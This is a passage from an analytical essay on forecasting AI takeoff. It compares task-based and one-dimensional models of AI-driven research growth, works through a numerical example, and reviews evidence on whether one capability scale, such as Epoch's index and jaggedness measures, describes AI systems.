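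### When AI outgrows hiring

The Cobb–Douglas version also gives a simple answer to the question of when AI starts to matter more than recruitment. If f stays fixed for a moment, total research grows at this rate:

growth of R = (1−f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

Davidson expected human input to software research to grow at 25% a year after the wake-up and took 100% as a round figure for the growth of effective compute. If AI does a fraction f of tasks, it contributes f × 100%, which overtakes 25% when f passes 0.25. The threshold for hardware research is nearly the same. Cognitive work has a weight of 0.7 and Davidson expected human input to grow at 17%, so AI overtakes it when 0.7 × f × 100% exceeds 17%, or when f passes about 0.24. AI's contribution takes longer to overtake the existing growth in spending on chips. That spending is already growing at 22% and, in his model, depends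 on the whole economy, where cognitive work has a weight of only 0.5, so AI has to do about 45% of tasks.

These figures are rough. As AI takes over a fraction f of tasks, the weight on human input falls from 1 to 1−f. Accounting for this lowers the software threshold to 20%. An elasticity below one raises the threshold, because each additional AI adds less. After considering both effects, Davidson guessed that the threshold was about 35%.

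The calculation also leaves out growth in f, the automated share of tasks. When AI takes over another task, AI output replaces human output on it. In the Cobb–Douglas version, this adds to research growth the annual rise in f multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio between AI output per automated task and human output per remaining task. The same rise in f therefore adds more when AI labour is already abundant. If the ratio is 1,000 and f rises by five percentage points a year, research grows by an extra 35% a year, more than the 25% from hiring. If AIs are so scarce that they only match people on each task, the same rise in f adds nothing.

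### Two conditions for an explosion

In a one-dimensional model where people still do some of the research, progress accelerates when AIs' share of research multiplied by r is above one, regardless of which tasks the AIs can do. Tadepalli's task-based model replaces this condition with two. Tadepalli uses it to examine whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers, a fixed stock of chips and an elasticity below one.

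The first condition is that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the AI labour that the same chips supply on tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli calls this efficiency, and it is essentially the r of the one-dimensional model. The second condition, which concerns tasks only people can do, is that each doubling of cumulative research also more than doubles the ceiling L/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ)). This requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink by more than a factor of 2^(1−σ).

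That factor measures how fast AI has to learn new tasks. It is about 1.3 at Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61. If people still do 40% of tasks, that share must fall to about 30% after one doubling of research and 23% after two. The human share has to halve with every doubling if the elasticity is close to zero, but almost any steady decline is enough if it is close to one.

Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AIs become cheaper to run but learn no new tasks, research speeds up only until it nears the ceiling. If they learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more work. A laboratory with 1,000 people and AIs that do the work of 500 more has the equivalent of at most 1,500 researchers, even if its AIs can do every task. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated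 researchers.

In this model, AI never learns the last task, yet progress can accelerate without limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones had emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli's condition depends instead on how quickly the human share shrinks. Researchers can try to measure that rate years before the share nears zero.

To measure it, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, this *time horizon* has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that research work has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's 96 test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.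 Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software, and so finds that each doubling of research shrinks the human share by a factor of 2.5. This raises the ceiling about elevenfold, far more than the condition requires.

By this estimate, AI is learning new tasks quickly enough. Efficiency is the tighter constraint, because its central estimate of 1.07 is barely above the threshold of one. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

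The capability estimate has a central value of 3.45, and any value above one is enough, but the estimate is less secure than this margin suggests. Using the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for either the elasticity or the distribution of tasks by length reduces it to about 1.4, and using the lowest values for both reduces it to about 0.5. The assumption that AI masters tasks in order of length is even more doubtful. Choosing a research direction may take an expert only ten minutes, but an AI with a horizon of several days could still be bad at it. If such tasks make up a fixed part of research, the human share stops shrinking no matter how long the horizon becomes.

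Tadepalli's model also still partly relies on the assumption it was designed to avoid, that quantity can replace quality. It treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it with fewer resources, so an AI with far better research judgement than any person appears only as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli finds the assumption easier to accept within one task than across all of research. That seems reasonable for tasks such as debugging, but for choosing what to work on, the objection that no number of first-year students could equal Alec Radford is about as strong as before.

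### Apples within reach

The formulas so far describe tasks that laboratories repeat, such as writing code or running tests. Improving an algorithm is different because it uses up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) builds on the common remark that AI picks only low-hanging fruit. It compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that can reach only up to a certain height.

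In the apple-picking model, how much an agent can contribute depends on who has already worked on the problem. If only people have worked on an algorithm, an agent can often improve it a lot, because they have left many improvements within its reach. If other agents have already worked on it, another one finds much less to improve. According to *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a forum post about the same model, one agent can be as good as one person, but two agents are not as good as two people. On what the post calls a very loose reading of the evidence, agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a professional could in a month, but further progress then required a stronger model or better software around it.

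This conflicts with R = L + qN, in which the thousandth copy adds as much as the first. It also differs from the constant-elasticity model in what happens after AIs reach their limit. In the constant-elasticity model, abundant AIs let people work permanently faster, because the automated tasks need doing again every month. In the apple-picking model, each generation of AI brings a one-time jump, after which more agents of the same generation add little. Further progress then depends mostly on people, or on how quickly new generations arrive.

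In both models, adding more copies of the same AI eventually stops helping, but each model leaves out something the other includes. As Tadepalli points out, Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant, so their model leaves out efficiency, the condition Tadepalli finds hardest to satisfy. Tadepalli's model makes ideas harder to find for people and AIs alike as research advances, so it can't represent a problem on which AIs have found everything they can but people can still find more.

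### Objections to counting tasks

Every result in this section depends on f, the share of tasks that AI can do, but f may not be well defined. The economy has no fixed list of tasks, as Davidson acknowledges, and AI will help create new ones. A list of every task in the economy in 1800 would have left out most of today's jobs.

Davidson replies that his model already represents much of this change. When the elasticity is below one, automated tasks lose importance and the others gain it, much as agriculture has shrunk as a share of the economy while education and health care have grown. A new kind of work can count as a new use for an old skill that AI hasn't yet mastered. A critic suggested to Davidson that the industrial revolution may have automated 70% or more of what people did before it, without any explosion. He agreed but didn't think this undermined the model. The ceiling formula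 shows how so much automation can happen without an explosion. At an elasticity of two thirds, automating 70% of tasks can multiply output by at most 37, or about 2.4% growth a year over 150 years. If the same automation happened within five years, growth could be much faster.

The reply is weaker for the end of takeoff. If the economy keeps creating tasks that AI can't do, an AI able to do everything on the 2020 list still leaves some work to people, and the ceiling remains. A modeller could raise the training threshold to cover the new tasks, but would have to know which tasks will exist when AI reaches it, and that depends on the forecast itself. The importance of new tasks depends mostly on whether an AI that can do all of today's cognitive work could learn a new job about as fast as a person. If it could, new tasks would make little difference, but Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their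 model that people have the advantage at them.

Davidson's model also assumes that workers change tasks instantly. When AI automates 20% of the work, everyone who was doing it moves to the other 80%, and nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. Davidson calls this unrealistic and expects that delays in moving people would slow takeoff. But he thinks the assumption is about right for tools like coding assistants, which take over part of a job and leave the same person to do the rest, though wrong for an AI that replaces every lorry driver. He expects AI research to resemble the coding assistant case, and since takeoff in his model depends mainly on AI research, he doubts that modelling the delays would change his forecasts much.

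This seems right for the early stages. Later, when AI does 90% of the tasks, the formula assumes that every researcher can spend ten times as long on the remaining tenth and be just as productive there. If the remaining work is mostly deciding which ideas to pursue, many good programmers won't be good at it, and the effective number of human researchers will fall as f rises.

Even with a fixed list of tasks and willing workers, f would be hard to measure. Davidson divides work into the smallest possible tasks, so that AI either can or can't do each one, and nobody records what people earn on tasks that small. As a rough check, he noted that the AI market was worth at most about $100 billion a year, while automating 1% of cognitive work would be worth about $500 billion. This suggested f was then below 1%.

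The measure also ignores cost, so an AI that could do a task only at enormous expense would still count as able to do it. Davidson thought this would rarely matter. At the prices of the time, renting enough chips to match a common estimate of the brain's computation cost about $10 an hour, and he expected the price to fall. He acknowledged that heavy demand for chips could push the price back up, and that some tasks might at first be very expensive for AI. In those cases he would rather track when automation becomes profitable than when it becomes possible.

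Tadepalli avoids part of the measurement problem by estimating how fast the human share is shrinking, which doesn't require knowing its current size. AI companies are in a better position to measure f directly. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic tried to do so by sorting its research on AI models into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each, but it published only the totals. Anyone making such ratings also has to decide how to count work that AI does under supervision, because people haven't stopped doing a task if they still have to supervise it.

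## The same AI workforce in both models: a worked example

Suppose a laboratory knows exactly which tasks its AIs can do. It has 1,000 researchers and runs 99,000 copies of an AI, each as productive as a person on any task it can do. The laboratory's research consists of ten tasks of equal weight. These numbers are illustrative.

In a one-dimensional model that counts each copy as one researcher, the two groups add up to 100,000 researchers, who do 100 times the research the people could do alone. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* likewise adds AI output to human output when AI is a perfect substitute for people. The one-dimensional total is the same whether the AI can do five of the ten tasks or all of them.

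### Five tasks out of ten

Without AI, the laboratory would have 100 people on each task. If the AIs take over five tasks, all 1,000 people move to the other five, which then have 200 each, twice as many as before. Each automated task gets 19,800 of the 99,000 AIs, or 198 times as much labour as before.

Total research is then an average of five 2s and five 198s, and the elasticity of substitution determines which kind of average. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, matches the standard cases to familiar formulas:

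- With no bottlenecks, it is the ordinary mean: (2 + 198) / 2 = 100.
- With Cobb–Douglas (an elasticity of one), it is the geometric mean: √(2 × 198) ≈ 20.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, it is the harmonic mean: 2 / (1/2 + 1/198) ≈ 4.
- With fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero), it is the smallest value: 2.

The ordinary mean reproduces the one-dimensional answer. The harmonic mean is easiest to understand in terms of time. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a team of 100 people one month. With 200 people, a step takes half a month, so the five human steps take two and a half months. The AIs finish all five of their steps in less than a day. The project therefore takes about a quarter of the original ten months, nearly all of it human work. Jones points out that computer scientists use the same average in Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a whole system to the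 speeds of its parts.

The table repeats the calculation for larger automated shares. The last four rows give total research as a multiple of what the 1,000 people could do without AI.

| | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.9 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on each remaining task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | No tasks left |
| AIs on each automated task | 19,800 | 12,375 | 11,000 | 9,900 |
| One-dimensional model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
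| Cobb–Douglas | 20 | 65 | 87 | 100 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 4 | 22 | 55 | 100 |
| Fixed proportions | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

In the last column, people have no tasks of their own, so they work alongside the AIs and bring the total on each task to 10,000. All four rules then give the same result. At f = 0.5 their results differ by a factor of 50, although the AIs are the same in every row.

The Cobb–Douglas figures include the gain from specialising. The shorter formula in the *Takeoff speeds report* omits this gain and would give about 10, 40 and 63 in the first three columns.

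### More AIs or more tasks

With an elasticity of 0.5, the calculation reduces to one line:

research multiple = 1 / ((1−f)² + f²/99)

The first term in the denominator comes from the people's tasks and the second from the AIs' tasks, where 99 is the number of AIs per person. As the number of AIs grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving the ceiling of 1/(1−f)² at this elasticity. The share 1−f is squared because automation helps in two ways. In the ten-step project, it halves the number of steps people have to do and doubles the number of people available for each.

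At f = 0.5 the laboratory is at 99% of its ceiling, so doubling the number of AIs would increase research by only 0.5%. Teaching the existing AIs a sixth task would increase it by 54%. At f = 0.9 the laboratory is at 55% of its ceiling, and doubling the AIs adds 29%. At f = 1 doubling them adds 99%, as it does at every value of f in the one-dimensional model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same pattern qualitatively, with each advance in software speeding up a larger share of the research as AIs take over more research tasks.

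Jones's ceilings are higher. With the same elasticity, he finds that research could speed up by at most 225 times if infinitely capable AI took over 90% of the tasks people now do, and by at most 4 times if it took over 25%, compared with 100 and 1.8 from the formula above. His figures are 2.25 times larger because he assumes a laboratory already spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs. In his limiting case, these inputs become so productive that they cost almost nothing. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on people, which buys 50% more of them, and the machines' tasks no longer slow down the rest, which adds another 50%. The gain would be smaller if AI improved only some of the equipment and left microscopes and particle accelerators as they are.

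### Discounting the AIs

The comparison so far has been unfair to the one-dimensional model, because few forecasters would count an AI that can do only half the tasks as a full researcher. Most would give it a q below 1, which R = L + qN allows.

To match a given research multiple, q must equal the multiple minus one, divided by 99. At f = 0.5, for example, q is 2.96/99, or about 0.03.

| Elasticity of 0.5 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.9 | f = 1 |
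|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research multiple with 99,000 AIs | 4 | 22 | 55 | 100 |
| Ceiling with unlimited AIs | 4 | 25 | 100 | None |
| Matching q | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1 |

With these values, the one-dimensional model gives exactly the same results as the task-by-task model. But q has to climb steeply near full automation, rising from 0 to 0.03 over the first five tasks and by 0.45 with the last one. Extending the trend from the first five tasks in a straight line would put q at about 0.06 at full automation and underestimate research at that point by a factor of about 14. Under Cobb–Douglas, the matching values are 0.19, 0.65, 0.86 and 1, which are much easier to approximate with a smooth curve.

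A worse problem is that q depends on how many AIs the laboratory runs. If it had only 1,000 AIs that could do five tasks, every task would have 200 workers, total research would double under any of the rules, and q would be 1. With 99,000 copies of the same AI, q is 0.03, and with 198,000 it is 0.015. A forecaster who measured q accurately in the small trial and applied it to the 99,000 copies would expect research to increase 100-fold, when it would only increase fourfold. A one-dimensional model avoids this mistake only if q falls as N rises, and the simplest way to find out how fast it should fall is to work out the task-by-task answer first.

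### When the speed-up arrives

With strong bottlenecks, most of the speed-up comes from the last few tasks the AIs learn. If the number of AIs stays at 99,000 and they learn one task after another, the first seven tasks raise research to about 11 times its original level when the elasticity is 0.5, and the last three raise it to 100 times. Under Cobb–Douglas, research reaches 46 times its original level after seven tasks. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, it reaches only 10 times after nine, and the tenth raises it to 100.

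One of Davidson's measures of takeoff is the time between doubling cognitive output and multiplying it by ten. In this example, that period runs roughly from the first task AIs learn to the fourth under Cobb–Douglas, from the third to the seventh with an elasticity of 0.5, and from the fifth to the ninth in fixed proportions. If AIs learn tasks at a steady pace, stronger bottlenecks mostly delay this stage of takeoff and make it only slightly longer. The steep rise comes after this stage, so this measure alone could leave out the biggest difference between the models.

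Holding the number of AIs fixed also understates the jump in research at the end. In takeoff models such as *GATE* (2025), the number of AIs grows along with the range of tasks they can do. Suppose that in the laboratory the number of AIs per person grows tenfold at each stage, from 9.9 when they can do five tasks to 99 at eight tasks, 990 at nine and 9,900 at ten. In the one-dimensional model with q at 1, the research multiples are 11, 100, 991 and 9,901. In the task-by-task model with an elasticity of 0.5, they are 3.6, 22, 92 and 9,901. The task-by-task multiple falls further behind at each stage until AIs can do the last task, when it rises more than a hundredfold.

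Some of that jump occurs because the example has only ten tasks. If the work consisted of 100 smaller tasks and the AIs could do 99 of them, 9,900 AIs per person would already produce about 5,000 times the original research, around half the final amount. The rise would still be steep, but it would begin before the AIs could do the last task.

Economists who model the whole economy with strong bottlenecks find a similar delay. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth won't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit the rest. He notes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a simulation by Jones and Tonetti in which the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but only when AI takes over the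 last of these tasks.

The one-dimensional model can also produce a sudden rise, though, so a sudden rise isn't evidence of bottlenecks. If AI labour starts at the equivalent of 99 people and grows tenfold every year, the model gives research multiples of 1.1, 2, 11 and 100 in successive years, so the first year would look almost normal. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues similarly that it is hard to draw a plausible picture in which AI progress shows up in GDP well before AI becomes superintelligent. To tell whether bottlenecks or a shortage of AI labour had kept research slow, a forecaster would need to know how much AI labour there already was when research was still growing slowly. If there was a lot, something other than a shortage of AIs was holding research back.

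### From research input to progress

All these multiples measure research input, not the rate of progress. A hundred times the input doesn't mean that a century of discoveries arrives in a year. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* converts research input into progress in a separate step.

The conversion matters because discoveries get harder. Suppose the field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work. In an ordinary year, 1,000 people add 10% to that total. With 100 times the input, as in the one-dimensional model, the total rises from 10,000 to 110,000 in a year, which is about 3.5 doublings instead of 0.14. Algorithmic efficiency therefore goes through about 25 times as many doublings as in an ordinary year, whatever the value of r. With four times the input, as at f = 0.5, it goes through 3.5 times as many. The gap between the two models shrinks from a factor of 25 to a factor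 of about seven, and it would shrink further in later years if the number of AIs stayed the same. Benjamin Jones likewise expects a burst of AI ability to speed up most research more at first than later on.

Duplicated work also reduces the gains. With Davidson's preferred exponent of two thirds, 100 times the input gives an initial speed-up of 22 times instead of 100, and four times the input gives a speed-up of 2.5 times.

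The example also assumes that labour is the only input. Suppose that one of the ten tasks is running experiments on a fixed stock of chips, so that neither people nor AIs can do more of it. With an elasticity of 0.5, 99,000 AIs able to do the other nine tasks would raise research input only about ninefold. Jones therefore expects the effect of superintelligent AI to vary between fields. It could be enormous in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experimental. He groups software design with mathematics, but that is less clear for AI software, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new algorithm works.

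## Whether one scale can describe what AI systems can do

The laboratory in the worked example knew exactly which tasks its AIs could do, but a forecaster has to predict this years in advance. Davidson's model does so with a single capability scale, on which each level of effective compute corresponds to a fixed set of tasks. This works only if AI's abilities improve together closely enough for one number to represent them. Whether they do is a separate question from whether AI output is interchangeable.

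### How researchers look for a common scale

To test whether one scale can describe AI systems, researchers check whether the systems that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions or exercises, also do well on others. Psychologists have done the same with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained these correlations.

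*Principal component analysis* summarises such a table. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between systems, and gives the share of the total variation that this sum captures. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the share is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains about 93% of the variance in standardized scores. With a correlation of 0.4, it explains 55%. It explains 25% even if the benchmarks are completely unrelated, so the share has to be well above 25% to mean much. *Factor analysis* goes further. It assumes that one or more hidden abilities produce the scores, with some error, and tests how well that assumption fits.

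Both methods explain differences between systems, and neither explains differences between tasks. Suppose three systems get these scores, in per cent:

| | Writing code | Reading diagrams | Choosing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| System B | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| System C | 80 | 50 | 0 |

The scores for code and diagrams rise together, so one component explains all the variation in them. Every system scores 30 points lower on diagrams than on code, but the analysis removes this gap by first subtracting each benchmark's average. The scores for choosing experiments are the same for every system, so they don't affect the result. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a large fixed gap between AI's best and worst tasks, and with tasks that no AI can do.

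### How much one number captures

Early studies disagreed about how many abilities lay behind the scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and they interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict the next word of a text. However, 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the statistical fit was poor. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. This may be the most useful finding for a forecaster, because it suggests that one change in training can move two abilities in opposite directions.

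Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a single general factor that explained 66% of the variation across 12 tests, but that factor alone fitted their data badly, so they had to add a narrower one. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between these two studies as a sign that the available tests don't meet the conditions factor analysis requires, such as covering nearly all the relevant abilities.

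In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) provided the best early evidence for a capability scale. They analysed the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The models belonged to 21 families, each trained in one way at several sizes. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation. This is close to what the idea of effective compute assumes. Using only systems weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on tasks that take many steps.

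The research group Epoch AI now maintains a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so old and new systems rarely take the same tests. They gave each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

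Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Systems tested on several benchmarks put the benchmarks' difficulties on a common scale, much as players who belong to two chess clubs make the clubs' ratings comparable.

Ho and his co-authors fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They say that a single number can't fully describe what an AI can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. The formula still fit well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

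Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. In this analysis the first component, general capability, captured only about half the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but its pattern was recognisable. Systems that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

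Claude's uneven performance across fields has lasted, though it may be fading. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude's general scores with separate scores for each field. Claude's software scores were still above its general scores, but two recent versions had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. These field scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at software or at mathematics, because the method scales every field to the same level as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

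Estimates of the general factor's strength vary widely. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component captured 90% of the variation among 19 systems on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. This result is hard to compare with Epoch's figure of about half because Krakauer used mostly older benchmarks and only systems with complete results, while Epoch used a larger set of newer benchmarks and filled in missing scores from similar systems.

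### Why the scores rise together

A language model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. A table of scores that includes both will therefore show a strong common factor whatever its cause, just as height and vocabulary rise together among children aged five to fifteen. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, nearly as high as the 0.79 within a field, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures.

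Krakauer tested how much of the common factor came from release dates by removing the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so systems that are better than expected for their release date on one benchmark tend to be better than expected on others. Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among systems released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four systems, as Krakauer acknowledges, and systems near the top of a test differ too little for correlations to mean much.

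Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After the common factor was subtracted, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, as though being good at one thing made a system worse at another. But the common factor weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each system's remaining scores had to add up to roughly zero, and a system above average on one benchmark had to be below average on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

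Size is another common cause of correlated scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied language models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns accounted for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in each system. A conventional factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which held 72% of the shared variation and partly tracked size. When Kearns included size and allowed for S-shaped progress, the analysis instead produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, allowing for S-shaped progress alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the change seems to come from the curve rather than from including size.

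Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used a much larger sample of more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard, though many were modified copies of a few original systems. The systems' size accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores. The researchers compared six possible structures and favoured one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted answers held back for testing only slightly better than a single factor did, with an average error of 0.21 instead of 0.23.

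A takeoff forecaster needs a scale that rises with effective compute, so a factor driven by model size is useful, even though psychologists might object that it isn't really intelligence. It is harder to know whether AI will improve at a task nobody trains it to do. Epoch's post on Claudiness describes two possibilities that would produce nearly identical benchmark tables. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

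*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives language models' shared basic objective of predicting Internet text as a reason to expect the deep world. Claude's uneven profile is weak evidence for the contingent world. According to Epoch's post, developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries is stronger evidence for it, though skills learned from such data might still carry over to other work.

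The answer matters for Davidson's model because it has no separate input for data. In a contingent world, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do only if developers also have suitable training material for each task. The scale could still work as long as developers had the resources to improve every capability at once. It would fail first on tasks that are hard to turn into training exercises.

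### Measuring unevenness

AI systems can have odd failures even when their scores show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across 156 language models on ten benchmarks. The researchers then gave ten leading systems tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People scored about 0.9 without notes. GPT-5, with a full record of its earlier moves, scored 0.63 in one version that showed the boxes only as images, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. Both versions required the same reasoning, so the failure is informative even though only 11 people took the test and the systems date from 2025 or earlier.

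*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such unevenness, which AI researchers call *jaggedness*. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the AI is above or below the human average, with a cap such as three in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values. It is zero for an AI that is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task.

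The worked example compares two Google systems on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for an imaginary system with perfect scores on both.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |

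Morris and her co-authors describe the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 as Gemini becoming smoother. Two tasks are too few to establish this, and the researchers meant their example only to illustrate the method. The tests also have maximum scores, so an AI that is already strong at mathematics has little room to pull further ahead, and any improvement at the puzzles reduces the index. The cap has a similar effect, because an AI more than three standard deviations above people at everything would have an index of zero, however uneven its abilities were.

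A profile also depends on how its designer divides up ability. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which places broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge beneath a general one. Morris's team see an advantage in having only ten to twenty categories, but caution that categories designed for people may miss abilities that people lack. They add that it is hard to tell whether a high score in a category will mean useful work until researchers have compared scores with performance on such work.

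Unevenness is much greater when people and AIs share a scale. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) added human test-takers to Epoch's method. Most people get nearly everything right on certain visual puzzles but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many AIs do the reverse. A single scale can't rank people and AIs correctly on both tests. The Lab therefore fitted four scales, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks with many steps) and older question-and-answer tests. The four scales predicted scores held back from the fitting far better than a single scale did.

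According to this analysis, in late August 2026 the best AIs were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge. In agentic work they were roughly level with skilled generalists, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not experts. The estimates are fragile because the Policy Lab had only 6% of the possible scores. To get a stable answer, it had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new versions of an AI usually improve. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

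An AI's performance can also be uneven within what looks like a single task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how an AI can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A benchmark score of 80% doesn't mean that AI can take over 80% of the work, because someone may have to check every answer if nobody can tell in advance which ones will be wrong.

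### Barak's argument about fitness for a job

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew a stronger conclusion from this unevenness when GPT-4 was new. In chess and Go, one rating measures a player's skill, and programs that became reasonably good soon surpassed every human player. Barak argued that no such number exists for general intelligence, or even for the intelligence a particular job requires. An AI that does a job half as well as a person is probably better than the person at some of the job's skills and far worse at others, and making the AI bigger improves those skills by different amounts. His example was GPT-4, which did well in many school examinations but could lose at noughts and crosses without identifying the loss.

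Barak also argued that size alone would not close the gaps quickly, because ability rises with the logarithm of computation. GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, yet their abilities overlapped considerably. He expected AIs to remain incomparable to people for a long time after AGI, and firms to reorganise work around AI's strengths instead of directly substituting it for workers. However, the pace of progress also depends on how fast computation grows, and Barak accepted that AI research done by AIs could make effective compute grow faster.

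The best reply is that a forecaster only needs a number that predicts when the weakest necessary skill will be good enough, not one that describes every skill. If all of a job's skills improve with effective compute, AI will be able to do the job when it reaches the level that the hardest part requires, however far ahead it is at the rest. Davidson's rising sea works this way.

There is some evidence that a single number can predict performance on work that combines several skills. Ho and his co-authors compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AIs can complete. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A single benchmark of science questions accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

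This answers part of Barak's argument. An average over many benchmarks is clearly a better guide to practical ability than most individual tests. But a time horizon also averages over many tasks, so the result mainly shows that two averages agree. Suppose a job requires a score of at least 80% at both writing code and reading diagrams. System C in the earlier example scores 80% and 50%, so it fails. A successor that scores 95% and 65% would still fail, even though its average is 80%.

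The Policy Lab's four scales don't remove this difficulty, because its formula lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which each benchmark requires all its skills at once, which is closer to Barak's picture of a job, but the calculations did not converge.

### From a score to a date

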